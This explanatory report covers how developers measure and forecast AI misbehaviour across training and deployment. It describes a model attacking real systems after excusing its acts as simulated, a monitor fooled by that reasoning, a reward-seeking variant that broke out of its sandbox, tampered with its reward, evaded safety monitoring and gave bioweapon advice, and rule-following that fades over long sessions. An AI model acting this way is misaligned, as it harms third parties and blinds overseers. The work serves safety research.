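Anthropic had not tracked biased reasoning across its training runs before the incidents. Afterwards, it wrote 12 scenarios that tend to provoke such reasoning, ran each five times on every model and checkpoint it tested, and had another model score the results from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). For Opus 5, the average score fell from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to 1.9 midway and 1.7 late. Mythos 5.1 started at about 1.9 and ended at 1.6.

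The company also searched the training rollouts themselves for milder cases. In the most common kind, a model noticed that it was breaking an instruction and went ahead because the tests wouldn't check. For three models, Anthropic gives both the rate during training and the results of the later tests:

| Model | Rollouts flagged early in training | Rollouts flagged late in training | Average biased-reasoning score | Severely harmful act in the security exercise |
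|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 2.0% | about 4 | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 1.7 | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.6 | 33% |

In late training rollouts, Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of the five models for which Anthropic counted these cases, and its rate had fallen during training. Anyone comparing the models on this basis would have picked it as the safest. The models trained on different tasks, which seriously weakens the comparison, but a developer who relied on the training record would have had the same problem.

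A narrower count gave slightly more warning. On certain website and computer tasks, Anthropic looked for risky or dishonest acts that the model excused on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. An early checkpoint of Mythos 5 did this in 0.65 percent of rollouts, far more than any other checkpoint measured. But late in training, Mythos 5's rate was 0.14 percent, lower than the 0.21 percent for Opus 5, which did much less harm in the security exercise.

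The websites were simulated during training, so the excuse was true and nobody was harmed. The same reasoning became dangerous when an evaluator mistakenly connected the model to the internet. A change in situation can therefore make a harmless behaviour harmful after training, even if the policy stays the same.

Because Anthropic had kept the checkpoints and rollouts, it could investigate biased reasoning, a behaviour that nobody had thought to count in advance. It found that biased reasoning did not become more common during training, which suggests that the rewards did not directly encourage it. The company still could not identify a single root cause.

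### Choosing between two versions

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. Training for the first included some environments designed to teach the model to respect limits. In one type, a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and the model earned reward only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Training for the second left out these environments and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions.

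The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier runs. Employees found this version much more usable, so the company released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out the environments a mistake. It had suspected that they made the model lazy, but no longer thinks they were particularly responsible for that.

A later experiment suggests that the choice may have left Mythos 5 with more biased reasoning. Anthropic trained another branch from a checkpoint midway through the model's reinforcement learning, using a broader set of these environments. The average score for biased reasoning was 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 in the final Mythos 5 and 2.8 in the new branch. The branch had more such environments than the rejected version, so the rejected version might not have done as well. But a difference within the usual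 variation between runs can still be real.

The product that reaches users also differs from the model in the tests. The security tests ran without the classifiers that block hacking in Anthropic's public products, and the company found that these classifiers would have stopped the three incidents it examined in depth. Other safeguards depend on the model's behaviour. One Anthropic monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent.

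### Behaviour over a long session

A released model's parameters stay fixed, but its behaviour can still change within a session because its earlier actions become part of its input. The runs in the incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions.

To see how much the model's own history mattered, researchers at Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points close to its harmful actions. They inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model had taken since reading it:

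| Turns since the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

A short test that states a rule just before the temptation to break it would suggest that the model obeys 90 percent of the time. In practice, users tend to state a rule at the start and then leave the model to work for hours.

When questioned shortly after it decided to publish the package, Mythos 5 acknowledged in about 88 percent of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250, this had dropped to about 15 percent, even though the evidence that the internet was real had kept growing.

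OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a similar experience with a model trained for long tasks. Limited use inside the company revealed failures that its tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. OpenAI found that improving the model on these tests also made it behave more safely in production, and recommends that tests match real sessions in content and length.

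### Training on flawed tasks

Anthropic suspected that flawed environments had contributed to its incidents. During a month-long freeze of its training tasks in spring 2026, it had flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken setups. To find out what such flaws can do, the company trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 real environments, an experiment it describes in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*. A model had exploited each environment in at least one earlier run, or reviewers had found it exploitable.

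According to Anthropic, the resulting model was strongly motivated to score well and willing to do harm to do so. In simulations it broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. It tampered with its own reward function, gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the simulated attacks.

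One simulation was based on parts of a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. The variant trained on flawed environments attacked the simulated site in 38 percent of runs (uncertainty range roughly 26 to 52 percent). Anthropic tested eight production models in the same simulation, and none attacked the site.

Anthropic's comparison of the same model before and after the extra training is good evidence that learning to cheat can cause serious misconduct elsewhere. Frequent reward hacking in a training record is therefore a reason to expect trouble well beyond the tasks where it occurred. The extent of that trouble is harder to estimate because the experiment used a high proportion of bad environments. Researchers could repeat it with flawed tasks making up 1, 5 and 20 percent of an otherwise normal run and measure the attack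 rate for each.

Reward-seeking also makes tests less reliable. OpenAI points out that the grader a reward-seeking model tries to please may be a reward model in training, an evaluator in a test or a monitor after release. Such a model will behave well in a broad audit if it infers that the auditor wants good conduct, but it may cheat on a task with a visible scoring script. To detect reward-seeking, an auditor could give the model the same task three times, once with no grader, once with a grader that rewards honesty and once with a grader that rewards only passing the tests. A model whose conduct changes with the grader is probably seeking reward, even if it behaves well in the first two versions.

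### Extrapolating from rare failures

A failure too rare to show up in tests can still occur many times a day once a model has many users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. Anthropic describes the work as forecasting whether risks will occur after a model is deployed, even with very limited test data.

One way to make such a forecast is to measure how close each prompt comes to causing a failure. Researchers can calculate the chance of a particular forbidden answer from the model's probabilities, without ever seeing the model produce it. In an invented example, they do this for more and more prompts and note the highest probability each time:

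| Prompts tested | Highest probability of the forbidden answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts raises the highest probability tenfold. If this pattern continues, the worst of 10 million prompts will produce the answer one time in ten. The share of prompts above any probability x appears to be about 10⁻⁸ ÷ x, which makes the average probability over all prompts about 2 in 10 million. At that rate, asking 10,000 questions and reading the answers would almost certainly reveal no cases, but a billion uses would produce about 190.

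Small errors in the trend have large effects when researchers extend it this far. If the highest probability grew by a factor of 6.3 with each step instead of 10, the worst of 10 million prompts would produce the answer 2.5 percent of the time. If it grew by a factor of 16, that figure would be about 40 percent. Researchers can check this kind of forecast by fitting the trend to 1,000 prompts and comparing its prediction for 100,000 prompts with the measured result.

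The method also assumes that users' prompts come from the same mix as the test prompts, so it could not have predicted the Mythos 5 incident from tests that contained nothing like it. It is better at predicting a specific answer, such as a recipe for a poison, than an attack that takes hundreds of actions and can proceed in many ways.

### Tests closer to real use

If researchers know how a model behaves in each type of situation, they can correct for a test mix that differs from real use. Suppose they measure how often a model breaks its instructions:

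| Situation | Share of tests | Share of use | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 30% | 80% | 0% |
| Ordinary programming | 30% | 19.9% | 1% |
| Impossible task with a forbidden way out | 40% | 0.1% | 60% |

The overall rate is 24.3 percent in the tests but 0.26 percent in use, or about 2,600 cases per million. If the tests leave out impossible tasks, the forecast drops to about 2,000 cases per million. This error is more serious than it looks because the missing 600 cases all come from impossible tasks, the kind of situation in which Mythos 5 attacked real systems.

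Small details of a test, such as the AI's name, can also matter. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI was not called Claude. Companies that build products on Claude may well rename it, so tests that use only the original name could underestimate misconduct in those products.

Other methods aim to make artificial tests more like real use. In March 2026, Anthropic published a study that measures how easily audit transcripts can be distinguished from real interactions, using a metric called the realism win rate. If a judge shown one transcript of each kind picks the real one only half the time, that judge cannot tell them apart. A model may notice clues that the judge misses, so a good result makes evaluation awareness less likely but does not rule it out. The study also examined whether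 giving the auditor resources from real deployments affects realism. Another study from the same month searches for categories of user requests that reliably make a model act out of character, which could help find situations that nobody had thought to test.

Researchers can also replay real sessions. Anthropic took the transcripts of its incidents, stopped them just before a harmful step, and let models choose what to do next. In the transcript from Mythos 5, Opus 5 declined to continue every time, while Mythos 5 declined only about 23 percent of the time. But in the transcript from an unreleased research model, Opus 5 almost never declined, while the older Opus 4.6 did so about 85 percent of the time. Such replays can begin with another model's actions, which the model being tested might never have taken, and most of Anthropic's replays covered only one turn.

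The same approach could work with ordinary user traffic. A developer would take a random sample of past conversations that it has permission to use, remove the old model's last answer from each, have the new model answer instead, and count how often it misbehaves. The sample would reflect how often different situations arose in past use, but it would miss new uses that people find for the new model. Sessions with many steps are also harder to replay, because after a few actions by the new model the recorded replies no longer match what it has done. To test the accuracy of these forecasts, a developer could record one for each new model before release and compare it with a count from the first month of real use.

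### Training a dropped behaviour back

A behaviour that no longer appears in tests may still have some probability of occurring. A direct way to check would be to reward the behaviour again briefly and see how quickly it returns. This is only a proposal, and no published test has compared the speed of return with how a model behaves after release.

In the flag game with plain policy gradient, researchers can estimate a strategy's probability fairly precisely from how long it takes to return, because a strategy that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as long. A language model won't follow this rule exactly, so researchers would need a comparison. They could reward the behaviour in a copy of the finished model and in a copy of the starting model, which never picked it up in training. If the behaviour reaches 30 percent of rollouts after 20 steps in the finished model and after 200 in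 the starting model, the finished model has evidently kept some of what it learned.

However, the finished model might learn everything faster. To rule this out, researchers would also time how long both models take to learn a behaviour new to them, such as using a rare word. If the finished model learns this no faster than the starting model, faster learning in general can't explain its head start on the old behaviour.

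Two published experiments come fairly close to showing how readily a model resumes a strategy it once relied on, but neither does so. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned the trait model on bad medical advice, which tested its resistance to a new bad influence. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues further trained models that had failed to learn the switch to the hammer, an action that had never been common.

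A fast return of the behaviour would matter most to customers who fine-tune the model, and to the developer if it trains the next version from the same checkpoint. For everyone else, it would be a reason to search harder for situations in which the behaviour still occurs. Researchers should run the test only on an isolated copy of the model and delete that copy afterwards, because the test deliberately restores the behaviour they were trying to remove.
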